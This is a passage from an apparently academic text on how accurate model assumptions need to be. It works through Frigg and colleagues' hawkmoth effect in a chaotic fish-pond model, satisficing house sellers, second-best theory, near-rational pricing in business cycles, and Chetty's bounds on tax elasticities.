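Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, gave a detailed example of what this can do to forecasts. They were attacking a maxim very close to Simon's principle, which they called the closeness-to-goodness link. According to it, a model that is close enough to the truth gives predictions that are close enough to what actually happens. They imagined a forecaster who wants to predict the number of fish in a pond each week. Let *r* be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's equation for the next week's value is

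4*r*(1 − *r*)

This is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. A small population grows quickly, and one that nearly fills the pond crashes. But the true equation is slightly different:

(1 − ε)4*r*(1 − *r*) + ε(16/5)*r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³)

With ε set at 0.1, the two equations agree exactly when the pond is empty, half full or full, and they never differ by more than half a percentage point in a single week. Suppose the pond starts exactly 30% full. For week four, the forecaster predicts that it will be 2.2% full, and the true figure is 2.5%. For week eight he predicts 45%, and the true figure is 35%. For week ten he predicts 4%, and the true figure is again 35%.

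Forecasters of chaotic systems never know the starting state perfectly, so they don't expect to predict the exact outcome. Instead, they usually run the equation from many possible starting points and report how often each outcome comes up. If the equation is right, the forecast becomes vaguer with time, but the probabilities remain trustworthy.

Frigg and colleagues showed that a slightly wrong equation can spoil this remedy. They took 1,024 starting points close to the true one, ran the true equation and the slightly wrong one from each, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, so a forecaster using the wrong equation would have considered what actually happened very unlikely.

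To see whether this was bad luck, they repeated the calculation with 2,048 randomly chosen sets of starting points. They measured the mismatch with relative entropy, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the 32 ranges, where *p* is the forecaster's probability for a range and *q* the true one. It is zero when the two forecasts are identical and could reach about 10.4 in these experiments. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, nearly as bad as the 8.23 in the first example.

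Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect. Erica Thompson introduced the term in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the initial conditions ruins a forecast. Frigg and colleagues consider the hawkmoth effect worse because reporting probabilities does not solve the problem.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, could lose the forecaster money. The forecaster opens a casino that takes bets on the state of the pond four weeks ahead and pays out at odds of one over his probability. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish start with £1,000 each. One always bets a tenth of his money on outcomes to which the forecaster gives a probability above a half, another on those between a quarter and a half, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues ran 2,048 such casinos, each with a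 capital of £1 million, most failed within a few rounds, and the last went bankrupt after 40.

The casino is a strict test because it keeps no margin, so even perfect probabilities would only let it break even on average. It is also sensitive to errors that are hard to see when comparing the two forecasts by eye. If the forecaster gives an outcome a probability of one in a thousand and it is really one in fifty, the error is only about two percentage points, but the casino pays out twenty times too much. Frigg and colleagues found that the casino could survive if it treated every probability below 0.2 as 0.2, and so never paid more than five times the stake. Whether a forecast is close enough therefore depends on how it is used. An angler deciding whether to visit the pond could have used the four-week forecasts safely.

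The example refutes the closeness-to-goodness link as Frigg and colleagues stated it, which requires forecasts to stay close at all times. It doesn't refute Simon's principle for a fixed horizon. At eight weeks, or any other fixed horizon, the forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones as ε approaches zero. But the error he can tolerate in his equation roughly halves with each extra week, so he would soon need a more accurate equation than any ecologist could hope for. Maxwell's reassurance also fails here, because the instability is not confined to a few isolated moments.

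### How common such failures are

Frigg and colleagues thought that the trouble extended beyond fish ponds. Their argument relied on a mathematical property called structural stability. Roughly, a system has this property if, after any small enough change to its equation, some continuous stretching of the scale turns the old trajectories into the new ones. Every system that moves continuously on a surface either has the property or is arbitrarily close to one that does, but in 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that this is not true of systems in general. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume their models lack structural stability unless they can show otherwise. They admitted that they knew of no rigorous proof that forecasts drift apart in systems that lack it.

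Frigg and colleagues had climate models in mind. The British projections known as UKCP09 gave probabilities for such things as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They doubted that any model could support such detailed forecasts, though they stressed that this cast no doubt on climate change itself.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected in two papers. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin 2016), they criticized an argument broad enough to threaten many kinds of mathematical models. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg 2016), they treated it as an argument by analogy from the pond to the climate, and looked for differences between the two that would weaken it. One obvious difference is that the pond forecasts are for a particular week, whereas most climate projections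 are for averages over decades.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accepted that a wrong equation sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but asked how often this happens. In the pond, the answer depends on how precisely the forecaster knows the starting fish population. If he knows it only to within 0.05, doubling spreads his forecasts across the whole range in four or five weeks. An error of 0.005 in the equation needs about eight weeks to grow as large. His forecast would therefore become vague before the wrong equation could make it misleading. Frigg and colleagues' result requires a forecaster who knows the starting population much more precisely.

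Nabergall and colleagues also denied that a lack of structural stability is anything like chaos. Chaos implies that errors grow at a certain speed. The definition of structural stability concerns only whether the trajectories of two systems have the same overall pattern, not how far apart they get or how soon. A frictionless pendulum, for example, lacks structural stability because with any friction at all it would eventually come to rest instead of swinging forever. Yet the frictionless equation predicts the next ten swings of a heavy pendulum very well.

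The pond illustrates the converse. Both of its equations take the population from 0 up to 1 as the pond goes from empty to half full, and back down to 0 as it fills. A continuous stretching of the scale does turn the trajectories of one into those of the other. So the forecasts failed even though the two systems are equivalent in the sense that structural stability requires. The pond is a good example of errors that double, but it doesn't support the claim that structural instability is what ruins forecasts. That claim seems to me the weakest step in Frigg and colleagues' argument, though their warning about chaotic systems still holds.

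They also object that the largest error in a single step is a poor measure of how close two equations are. A curve with tiny, rapid ripples could stay within 0.005 of the forecaster's curve and still have completely different slopes, and the slopes determine how fast errors grow. This is a fair point in general, but it doesn't apply here, because the slopes of the forecaster's curve run from 4 to −4 and those of the true curve never differ from them by more than 0.08.

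### Whether long-run averages survive

A wrong equation might still predict averages correctly. When Frigg and colleagues ran the pond simulation for longer, the two forecasts became similar again by weeks 16 and 32, as both settled towards the same long-run pattern. Under the forecaster's equation, the pond is half full on average and less than a tenth full in about one week in five. An equation that is useless for predicting the tenth week can give a good estimate of how often the fish nearly die out. Nabergall and colleagues argued that small changes to a model mostly leave such long-run statistics intact.

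Frigg and colleagues had already answered that nothing guarantees this. A small change to the forecaster's equation shows they were right. If we replace the 4 with 3.990267, the result for any one week changes by at most 0.0024, less than half the error in the original example. But the population now settles into a cycle that repeats every five weeks, at about 50%, 99.8%, 1%, 4% and 15% of capacity. Its long-run average is 34% instead of 50%.

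However, this happens only in a band of coefficients less than a ten-thousandth wide. Nearly all the coefficients around it give chaotic populations with averages much closer to a half. Such bands occur arbitrarily close to 4, so the long-run average is not continuous there, but a slightly wrong coefficient is very unlikely to fall in one. Nabergall and colleagues are therefore right about what usually happens in this family of equations.

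The climate raises a further difficulty because, as Frigg and colleagues pointed out, it isn't stationary, so it has no fixed long-run pattern for a model to settle into. A modeller who wants averages for the 2080s has to predict how those averages will shift as conditions change, and the pond's recovery by week 32 doesn't help much with that.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, found that the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a wrong equation can be a problem in some cases, and they differ mainly over how many. Lam warned against reading Smale's theorem as a result about most systems. It shows that some systems have no structurally stable systems near them, which leaves open whether a particular class of climate models is stable. But he held that a difference in overall pattern can matter for prediction, since a model that settles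 into the wrong kind of behaviour may well give the wrong numbers too. He also noted that nobody knows how long a lack of structural stability would take to affect a climate projection.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, rejected the criticisms and restated the argument to say that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its equations limit in principle how well it can supply probabilities for decisions. This is more modest than a claim about most models, but it still needs to specify how far ahead the model is meant to predict. The frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable, but this limit doesn't matter to someone predicting its next ten swings.

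Lam recommended checking that each prediction is stable enough for its purpose, without requiring the whole model to be structurally stable. This is close to what Duhem asked for. Modellers can vary the equations as well as the starting values and see how much the prediction changes by the date they care about. But they can only try the variations they think of, so the true equation may lie outside the range they have tested.

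## A house seller who accepts the first good offer: is satisficing approximate maximizing?

The forecaster's equation for the fish pond was slightly wrong, but it still described a population that grows and crashes. The assumption that people maximize could be wrong in a more basic way, because Simon held that people who face hard choices usually settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Economists can use Simon's own principle of continuity to defend their theory against him only if such a satisficer behaves roughly as a maximizer would, and is not a different kind of agent.

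Simon's example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He counts any offer above that as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, a term he took from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin. One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He added that treating all satisfactory prices alike is a good enough approximation if extra money matters much less to the seller beyond a certain point.

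Simon also proposed, as a "vague principle", that a person's aspirations rise when he finds satisfactory options easily and fall when he has trouble finding them. A seller who gets no good offers can also look for more buyers instead of lowering his price, perhaps by advertising in another town. Simon described someone who relies more on searching than on lowering his aspirations as more persistent.

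### Two sellers and a rise in costs

Suppose a house attracts offers between $200,000 and $300,000, with every price in that range equally likely. Call the bottom of the range 0 and the top 1. Each offer costs the seller 0.005, or $500, in advertising and time, and buyers he refuses do not come back. If he accepts anything above a threshold *a*, he waits for 1/(1 − *a*) offers on average and sells at an average price of (1 + *a*)/2. After costs he nets

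(1 + *a*)/2 − 0.005/(1 − *a*)

The best threshold is 0.9. The next offer has a one-in-ten chance of beating 0.9, and beats it by 0.05 on average when it does, so waiting for it is worth 0.005, which equals the cost of waiting. A maximizer therefore waits for ten offers on average and nets 0.9. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration of 0.8 waits for five and nets 0.875. He is $2,500 worse off on a house worth nearly $300,000, so his payoff is near-optimal.

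If the cost of each offer rises to 0.02, or $2,000, the maximizer lowers her threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, because the best threshold for a cost *c* is 1 − √(2*c*). This halves her expected wait. The satisficer keeps his old aspiration, which happens to be the best one at the new cost, so he now does exactly as well as the maximizer. But an economist who used the theory of maximizing to predict his response to the higher cost would expect his wait to halve, when it actually stays the same.

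This can happen because payoffs change little near the best choice, so a seller can behave quite differently from a maximizer and lose only a small amount. A closer approximation to maximizing does give a similar prediction. A seller who stayed within $100 of the best possible result at both costs would have to lower his threshold by between about 0.07 and 0.13, close to the maximizer's 0.1. But a seller who loses $2,500 at one of the two costs might not change his threshold at all.

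### Letting the aspiration adjust

Simon did not give an exact rule for how aspirations change, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. The table compares the two sellers with three others. The first starts with an aspiration of 0.98 and lowers it by 0.02 after each refusal. The other two are dealers who sell many similar houses and adjust their aspirations from one sale to the next, so their figures are for the levels at which their aspirations settle. One dealer budgets 0.025 for finding a buyer, and raises his aspiration if he spent less than that and lowers it if he spent more. The other raises his aspiration if the final price beat it by more than he spent on the search, and lowers it if the price beat it by less.

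| Seller | Average wait, cost 0.005 | Net | Average wait, cost 0.02 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 offers | 0.900 | 5 offers | 0.800 |
| Fixed aspiration of 0.8 | 5 offers | 0.875 | 5 offers | 0.800 |
| Falling aspiration | 8.5 offers | 0.872 | 8.5 offers | 0.744 |
| Search budget | 5 offers | 0.875 | 1.25 offers | 0.575 |
| Comparing gain with cost | 10 offers | 0.900 | 5 offers | 0.800 |

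The seller whose aspiration falls doesn't respond to higher costs, because he adapts to the offers he gets and costs don't change those. The dealer with a budget responds in the right direction but far too strongly. When costs quadruple, he can afford only a quarter as many offers, and his aspiration drops to 0.2. The last dealer matches the maximizer exactly, although he knows nothing about the probabilities of different offers. With an aspiration of 0.9, he spends 0.05 per sale and beats his aspiration by 0.05, so on average he has no reason to change it.

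In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that in the long run, choosing with aspirations that adapt might be equivalent to choosing optimally with search costs included. The last dealer shows that it can be, but adapting may take many sales. If he moves his aspiration by a tenth of the difference after each sale, he needs about five sales to get halfway from 0.9 to 0.8 after the rise in costs. A family that sells a house every fifteen years would never sell enough houses to adjust that far.

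*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) quotes a 1959 passage in which Simon made the general point. In equilibrium, a perfectly adapting organism's behaviour depends only on its goals and its environment. To predict what the organism does in the short run, or when the environment is complex and changes quickly, one must also know "its mechanisms of adaptation". The theory of maximizing therefore predicts the behaviour of professional dealers in a steady market better than that of families selling their homes.

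### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

Many economists would say that the satisficer is in fact a maximizer. In 1961 George Stigler argued that someone shopping for a second-hand car should keep looking until the cost of one more search equals what he expects to gain from it. On this view, someone who stops at a good enough car has maximized, once we count the trouble of looking further. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a broader version in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The principle of maximizing expected utility concerns which acts to choose, not how to arrive at them. If calculating takes effort, habits and rules of thumb may be the most efficient way to maximize.

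Simon had worked out the mathematics behind this reply for the house seller in an appendix to his 1955 paper. In his version, the seller pays nothing for each offer but can set a final day on which he will take whatever he can get. On any earlier day, the lowest price he should accept is the price he can expect if he refuses and chooses optimally from then on. If he has three days and gets one offer a day from our range, he expects 0.5 on the last day, so he should accept anything above 0.5 on the second. Refusing on the first day is therefore worth 0.625, which is his threshold for that day.

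Simon pointed out that to calculate how long to search, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all future offers. Someone who finds the original choice too hard is unlikely to find it easier to estimate the costs and returns of every further step in the search. The calculation also takes time, and a seller who wanted to optimize that time as well would first have to work out how long to spend calculating. Simon thought people avoid these calculations by starting with a high price, watching what offers come in and adjusting.

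His answer is convincing about how people choose, but it doesn't establish what they choose. The dealer who compares gain with cost makes no such calculations and still reaches the best threshold, as Schwarz's argument would suggest. But the dealer with a search budget also uses a rule of thumb, and he does terribly when costs rise. An economist can't tell from the theory of maximizing which rule people use, so she has to observe what they do.

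The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a seller pays $500 per offer and accepts anything above 0.8, an economist can still call him a perfect maximizer by saying that he dislikes viewings so much that each offer really costs him $2,000. She can test this explanation if advertising later adds $1,500 per offer. His total cost per offer would then be 0.035, so he should lower his threshold to about 0.74 and wait for an average of 3.8 offers instead of five. If he still holds out for 0.8, she can only save the theory by assuming that his dislike of viewings fell when the advertising cost rose.

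In some experiments, search costs don't adequately explain why people fail to maximize. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes one in which people try to predict a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os. Always guessing X is easy and is right 70% of the time. Most people instead look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time. Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality helps explain this. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits a person's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Looking for patterns is a reasonable procedure in most of life, but it doesn't help people predict a random sequence.

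### The best choice in a simplified world

In his Nobel lecture, Simon distinguished two ways to satisfice. People can find the optimum for a simplified picture of the world, or they can find a satisfactory choice in a more realistic one. He had used the first method when he helped design rules for how much a factory should produce when sales fluctuate. He and his colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, so that, for example, being twice as far from the ideal stock level costs four times as much. Under that assumption, the best rule is a simple linear formula that requires only a forecast of average sales, not the probabilities of unusually high or low sales. The rule is optimal if costs are quadratic, and otherwise satisfactory at best.

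Simon said that neither method is better in general. A calculated threshold can fail when the assumed range of offers is wrong. Suppose a seller calculates a threshold of 0.9 on the assumption that offers go up to 1, but the market has weakened and they stop at 0.9. If he sticks to his calculation, he never sells. A seller who starts with a threshold of 0.98 and lowers it by 0.02 at a time sells after about 13 offers and nets 0.75, compared with 0.81 for someone who knew the true range. Artinger and colleagues find the same pattern in research on satisficing, which typically does worse than optimizing when people know all possible outcomes and their probabilities but can do very well when they don't.

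### When correcting one mistake makes things worse

Replacing false assumptions with true ones, one at a time, does not always improve an economist's predictions, though the discussion so far suggests it would. Consider a seller who faces the original cost of 0.005 per offer but makes two mistakes. He expects every offer to be 0.1 higher than it will be, and he thinks each one costs him four times as much as it does. He sets his threshold at 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is exactly right. If a friend corrects only his optimism about offers, his threshold falls to 0.8 and he loses $2,500 on average. If the friend corrects only his view of the costs, his threshold rises to 1 and he never sells.

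Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, shows that this problem is general. People who put too little weight on the future may save too little for retirement, but if they also overestimate how much they will spend when they retire, they may save the right amount. Correcting one such bias can help or harm. If there are undiscovered biases, even correcting all the known ones might make things worse.

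In *Second-best probability weighting*, Herold and Netzer (2023) argue that two well-known errors in human choice offset each other. People tend to give large gains and losses too little weight compared with small ones, and they overestimate small probabilities. Suppose someone values gains and losses by their square roots, and is offered a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $1,600 and a 90% chance of losing $100. The gamble pays $70 on average. With the correct probabilities, she values it at 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5 and turns it down. If she thinks her chance of winning is 25%, she values it at 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 10 = 2.5 and accepts. Herold and Netzer suggest that evolution may have preserved the second error because it makes up for the first, though in most cases only partly.

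The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the classic account of this problem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy works as well as it can only if it meets several conditions. They proved that if it can't meet one of them, meeting the rest may no longer be the best policy. In a passage Besharov quotes, they denied that a situation which meets more of the conditions is necessarily, "or is even likely to be", better than one which meets fewer.

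Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls the main example from the theory of second best. A small country imports two goods and cannot remove its tariff on one of them. Free trade would be best overall, but while that tariff remains, removing the other may not be the best policy. If the goods are printers and ink, and the fixed tariff is on ink, people buy too little ink, and the best policy is to subsidize printers. If the two imports and the country's own product are all substitutes for one another, the best tariff on the second import is between zero and the tariff on the first.

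Philosophers have often taken the theorem to prove more than this. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, point out that the theorem doesn't rule out a second-best situation that resembles the ideal. It also applies only when the conditions interact. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes who can get medicine for only one of them should still take it. But if one pill treats her heart and the other only relieves the first pill's side effects, taking the second alone is pointless. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem is about the ratios at which quantities trade off, so it has little bearing on whether to get close to an ideal in general.

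The theorem carries over to prediction in one important way, because a scientist who cannot remove one false assumption may predict better by adding another. For instance, pretending that air sticks to a pendulum can make up for ignoring how the air really flows around it. In prediction, false assumptions can offset each other even when they don't interact. The house seller's two mistakes add up to zero, since one raises his threshold by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1. Errors in a prediction can cancel because one may be too high and the other too low, unlike two separate harms to a patient.

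How often correcting one error makes a prediction worse depends on where the errors come from. If two errors add together and are independent, typically similar in size and equally likely to go in either direction, correcting one makes the prediction worse a little over a third of the time. But on average it halves the squared error, so it is worth doing. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has similarly argued that governments that can reach neither the best nor the second-best outcome should often follow the ideal rules wherever they can. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) replies that the effect of any one change depends on its context. This objection is strongest when the errors have been selected to offset each other, which could happen if people with badly unbalanced biases went bankrupt, or if an economist adjusted her model until it fitted past data.

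This is consistent with Simon's principle, which requires all the assumptions to be close to the truth at once. If the seller overestimated offers by only 0.01 and their cost by about a fifth, his mistakes would still cancel, but correcting only one would move his threshold by just 0.01 and cost him less than $60 on average. The danger comes from counting the true assumptions without measuring how far off the others are.

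Errors that cancel may also stop cancelling when conditions change. When the true cost of an offer rises to 0.02, the seller with two large mistakes thinks it is 0.08 and lowers his threshold to 0.7. His average wait falls from ten offers to about three, whereas the maximizer's falls to five. An economist who had watched him only before the rise would have had no reason to doubt that he was a perfect maximizer.

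## Firms that set almost the best price

A house seller who keeps his old threshold when costs rise may lose very little, but an economist who expected him to maximize would mispredict his behaviour. In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued that mistakes of this kind could cause booms and recessions even if each one barely hurt the firm that made it. They set out the argument in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle* and *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* Simon's evidence about businessmen didn't show how much profit they miss. Akerlof and Yellen supposed that firms miss hardly any, and asked whether the economy would then behave as if firms maximized profit.

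### Why a small error in price costs so little

Suppose the owner of a car park has almost no running costs, and 200 − 10*p* drivers park there each day when she charges *p* dollars. She earns the most at $10, when 100 drivers pay her $1,000 in total. If she charges $10.50, 95 drivers park and she earns $997.50, so a 5% error in the price costs her 0.25% of her profit. A 10% error costs her 1%, and a 1% error costs her ten cents.

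The same thing happens near the top of any smooth hill. Let π(*p*) be the profit at price *p*, and *p*\* the best price. Near *p*\*,

π(*p*) ≈ π(*p*\*) + π′(*p*\*)(*p* − *p*\*) + ½π″(*p*\*)(*p* − *p*\*)²

The slope π′(*p*\*) is zero, because otherwise the firm could earn more by raising or lowering the price. The middle term therefore vanishes, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Economists call such a loss second order. The number of drivers changes in proportion to the price, so that effect is first order. When the error is small enough, a first-order effect is always much larger than a second-order one.

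Akerlof and Yellen based their definition of near-rational behaviour on this. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Jones and Stock, 1987) summarizes the definition: an agent's response to a shock is near-rational if its loss is second order in the size of the shock, compared with the best the agent could have done individually.

### A change in the money supply

In Akerlof and Yellen's model of the business cycle, each firm sells a slightly different product, so it can raise its price without losing all its customers. If the average price is *P* and the money supply is *M*, a firm that charges *p* sells an amount proportional to

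(*p*/*P*)^(−η) × *M*/*P*

where η measures how readily customers switch to other firms. Firms also pay more than they would need to pay to find workers, because better-paid employees work harder. This leaves some people unemployed who would gladly work at the going wage, so firms can expand without bidding wages up.

Suppose the money supply rises by 5%. If every firm maximizes, all prices and wages rise by 5% and no firm produces more than before. But some firms may keep their prices unchanged for a while. The table shows what happens if η is 3 and a firm needs 1% more labour to produce 0.75% more. To keep the arithmetic simple, only prices stick in this example, though Akerlof and Yellen let wages stick too.

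| Firms that keep their old price | Rise in output | Rise in employment | Profit these firms lose by not adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – |
| A quarter | 3.3% | 4.5% | 0.20% |
| Half | 4.3% | 5.8% | 0.08% |
| Three quarters | 4.7% | 6.4% | 0.04% |

When half the firms keep their old price, each of those firms could raise its profit by less than 0.1% by changing it. Yet employment rises by nearly 6%, while the theory that all firms maximize profit predicts no change.

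When only a quarter of the firms keep their old prices, the effect is still two thirds of its full size. The other firms maximize profit, but they raise their prices by only 2.2% because they don't want to charge much more than the competitors who haven't raised theirs. When half the firms keep their old prices, the rest raise theirs by only 1.4%. A firm also loses less by keeping its old price when more of its competitors do the same, because the best price is then closer to the old one.

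"Profit" here means revenue minus wages, which is half of revenue in this example. If a firm also has to pay rent and interest, and keeps only 5% of its revenue, the 0.08% becomes 0.8% of what it keeps. That is still small, but an owner might notice it.

The model also poses a problem for Friedman's argument that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized profit. Competition may well ruin a firm whose prices are far from the best ones, but it is unlikely to ruin a firm that loses 0.08% of its profit for a few months. Such firms are enough to change employment.

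### What the result needs

The firms' errors add up only if they go in the same direction. If half the car parks in a city charged 5% too much and the other half 5% too little, about as many drivers would park as if every price were right. Firms that ignore an increase in the money supply all charge too little, so their errors add up.

The shock also has to be fairly small. If the money supply rises by 20% and half the firms keep their old price, those firms lose 1.2% of their profit, about fifteen times as much as with a 5% rise. More of them will probably think it worth printing new price lists. The theory of maximizing is therefore likely to predict firms' responses to a large shock better than their responses to a small one, which is unusual for an approximation.

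Profit must vary smoothly with whatever the firm gets slightly wrong. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that leaves its price unchanged can lose all its sales, because nobody buys from a firm that charges even a little too much. Akerlof and Yellen assumed imperfect competition, but conjectured that their result didn't depend on it. Jones and Stock confirmed this with a competitive market in which some firms get their hiring slightly wrong instead of their prices. When demand rises, these firms hire enough people to meet it at the going wage, without checking whether the last worker brings in as much as he is paid. Wages rise and the profit-maximizing firms employ fewer people, but total employment still rises in proportion to demand.

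In their model, a second-order loss can still be large. Suppose that wages are two thirds of output, the two kinds of firm start out equally large, and a 1% higher wage brings in 0.5% more labour. For total output to rise by 1%, the firms that follow demand have to expand their workforce by about 13%, while the maximizers shrink theirs by about 10%. The firms that follow demand then lose about 2% of their profit, a large loss for a 1% change in output. The loss does shrink with the square of the shock, but the coefficient on that square is large here and has to be worked out for each application.

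If the effect is measured in welfare rather than output or jobs, a further condition for a large effect is that the firm's best price was already inefficient for society. When the car park's owner charges $9.50 instead of $10, she loses $2.50. Five more drivers park, and their parking is worth $9.75 to them on average and costs nobody anything, so the city as a whole gains about $49. The gain is large because, at $10, some spaces stood empty that drivers would have paid a lower price to use.

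Suppose the city runs the car park and charges nothing, which is the best price for everyone taken together. If it charges 50 cents by mistake, it again changes the number of drivers by five. But those five valued parking at only 25 cents on average, so the loss is $1.25. When an equilibrium is socially optimal, a small deviation has only a second-order effect on welfare, however much it changes what people do. Akerlof and Yellen's economy isn't optimal, because firms charge more than their products cost to make and people who want jobs can't find them.

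Economies are rarely optimal, so this condition is easy to meet. Jones and Stock note that Akerlof and Yellen's second paper gives a wide range of examples in which actions that cost the individual almost nothing have large social costs or benefits. Hassan and Mertens later applied the idea to the stock market in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (2011). They found that small errors by investors could cost each household almost nothing and still have a first-order cost to society, partly because of feedback through prices.

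Standard theory can also benefit when people ignore small gains. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* points out that even the smallest wheat trader could raise the price a tiny bit by holding back some grain, but nobody bothers to do this for a few cents. The assumption that traders take the price as given therefore works well because people ignore such small gains.

### How much behaviour a small loss allows

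Many different actions earn almost as much as the best one, so a firm can make nearly the maximum profit without acting much like a firm that makes the maximum. If the car park's owner is willing to lose 1% of her profit, she can charge anything from $9, which brings in 110 customers, to $11, which brings in 90. To conclude that her price is within ten cents of the best one, we would have to assume that she won't accept losing more than ten cents of her $1,000 daily profit.

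Simon's principle of continuity still holds here, because the range of possible prices shrinks to the single best price as the tolerated loss shrinks to zero. But the range shrinks only with the square root of the loss, so the ratio of the range to the loss grows without limit, as with the marble just above the table. Someone who measures how close firms are to maximizing by the profit they miss will find them very close, and can still be far off in predicting their prices.

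The economist John Cochrane used this to question well-known tests of the permanent-income theory, which says that a household bases its spending on what it expects to earn over many years. If it learns in January that it will get a tax refund in April, it should start spending more in January. Economists had tested predictions like this on national data and rejected them. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated how much a consumer would lose by ignoring the theory and spending exactly his income each period. In the settings that popular tests assumed, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter.

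An example makes these figures less surprising. Suppose a household would do best to spend $10,000 this quarter, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to it when it spends twice as much. If it spends $100 too much, it is worse off by only about 50 cents, because it enjoys the extra spending almost as much as it would have enjoyed spending the money later.

Cochrane concluded in his working paper that none of the theory's predictions hold once there are small costs of getting information or making transactions, and that such costs could explain the rejections. If households lose only a dollar a quarter by ignoring the theory, the failed tests aren't good evidence against it, but a successful test of the same kind wouldn't have been good evidence that households were maximizing either.

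The result also depends on the use of national data. National income changes little from one quarter to the next, whereas a worker who loses his job may lose half his income at once. If the household in the example cut its spending from $10,000 to $5,000 for a quarter to match its income, instead of drawing on its savings, it would be worse off by about $1,900. The permanent-income theory could therefore firmly predict how people respond to losing a job, even if it makes no firm prediction about how the nation responds to a tax refund.

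On his website, Cochrane describes the range of behaviour with trivial costs as a measure of "economic standard errors" for a model's predictions. This partly answers Simon's complaint about significance tests, because an economist can measure a deviation from the theory in dollars and ask whether it is larger than people would tolerate.

### Bounds on how people respond to taxes

Raj Chetty's *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions* (2012) turned the idea into a general method. An elasticity is the percentage by which people change how much they buy, or how much they work, when the price or wage changes by 1%. Economists want to know the elasticity that reflects people's preferences, but they observe people who may not have noticed a change or found it worth responding to. Chetty assumed only that people's average loss from failing to respond is below some fraction τ of what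 they spend on the good.

If the true elasticity is η, a purchase that is off by a small fraction *x* of the best amount costs about *x*²/(2η) of the spending on it. The average purchase can therefore differ from the best one by up to

√(2ητ)

With an elasticity of 1 and a tolerated loss of 1%, the range is about 14% in either direction. If the elasticity is zero, as it might be for an essential medicine, the range is zero too, because people who would buy the same dose at any price must lose a great deal by taking the wrong one.

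Such a wide range makes small price changes nearly useless for learning about preferences. Suppose the price of a good rises by 20% and people respond with an observed elasticity of 0.2. If they tolerate a loss of 1%, Chetty calculates that the true elasticity could be more than 2. If the price had risen by 40%, the true elasticity could be at most 0.85.

He applied the method to studies of how taxes affect working hours. The American tax reform of 1986 let most people keep more of each extra dollar they earned. Someone earning $100,000 with a true elasticity of 0.5 should have responded by earning another $13,000. But after allowing for the extra work, they would have been only $1,000 a year better off, which might not be worth the trouble of finding a new job or more hours. So it is not surprising that many studies found almost no response over the first few years. More people may respond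 in the long run, because the gain comes every year but they have to look for the new job only once.

Chetty collected fifteen estimates of this elasticity, which averaged about 0.15. If people tolerate losing 1% of their take-home earnings, all fifteen estimates are consistent with any single true elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54. The smallest tolerated loss that reconciles them is 0.5%, which implies an elasticity of 0.33. The true elasticity can be higher than the average estimate because people who ignore a tax change make the response look too small. The lower limit of 0.28 comes from studies of unusually large tax changes, which people had more reason to notice. With a tolerated loss of 5%, the range widens to 0.15–1.23.

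A large enough tolerance would excuse any failed prediction, so Chetty reported how much tolerance was needed to reconcile each set of results. For studies of whether people work at all, rather than how many hours they work, it was 18% of take-home earnings. Chetty did not think that small frictions could explain differences this large, and concluded that some groups, such as single mothers on low incomes, may really respond more than others.

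The bounds depend heavily on the theory they start from. Chetty warned that they are valid only if the standard model is right apart from these frictions, and that they provide no "excuse for failing to build an accurate model". His model leaves out uncertainty, limits on borrowing, and the skills people gain by working. It also assumes that everyone has the same elasticity in every study. Each end of the range comes from the most restrictive study, so one biased study can move it. When Chetty added studies of top earners and comparisons between countries, the range narrowed to between 0.47 and 0.51. He preferred the wider range, because top earners may have changed what they reported to the tax authorities rather than how much they worked, and countries differ in many ways besides taxes. The 1% tolerance is also only a benchmark that he found plausible.

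### When payoffs do pin down behaviour

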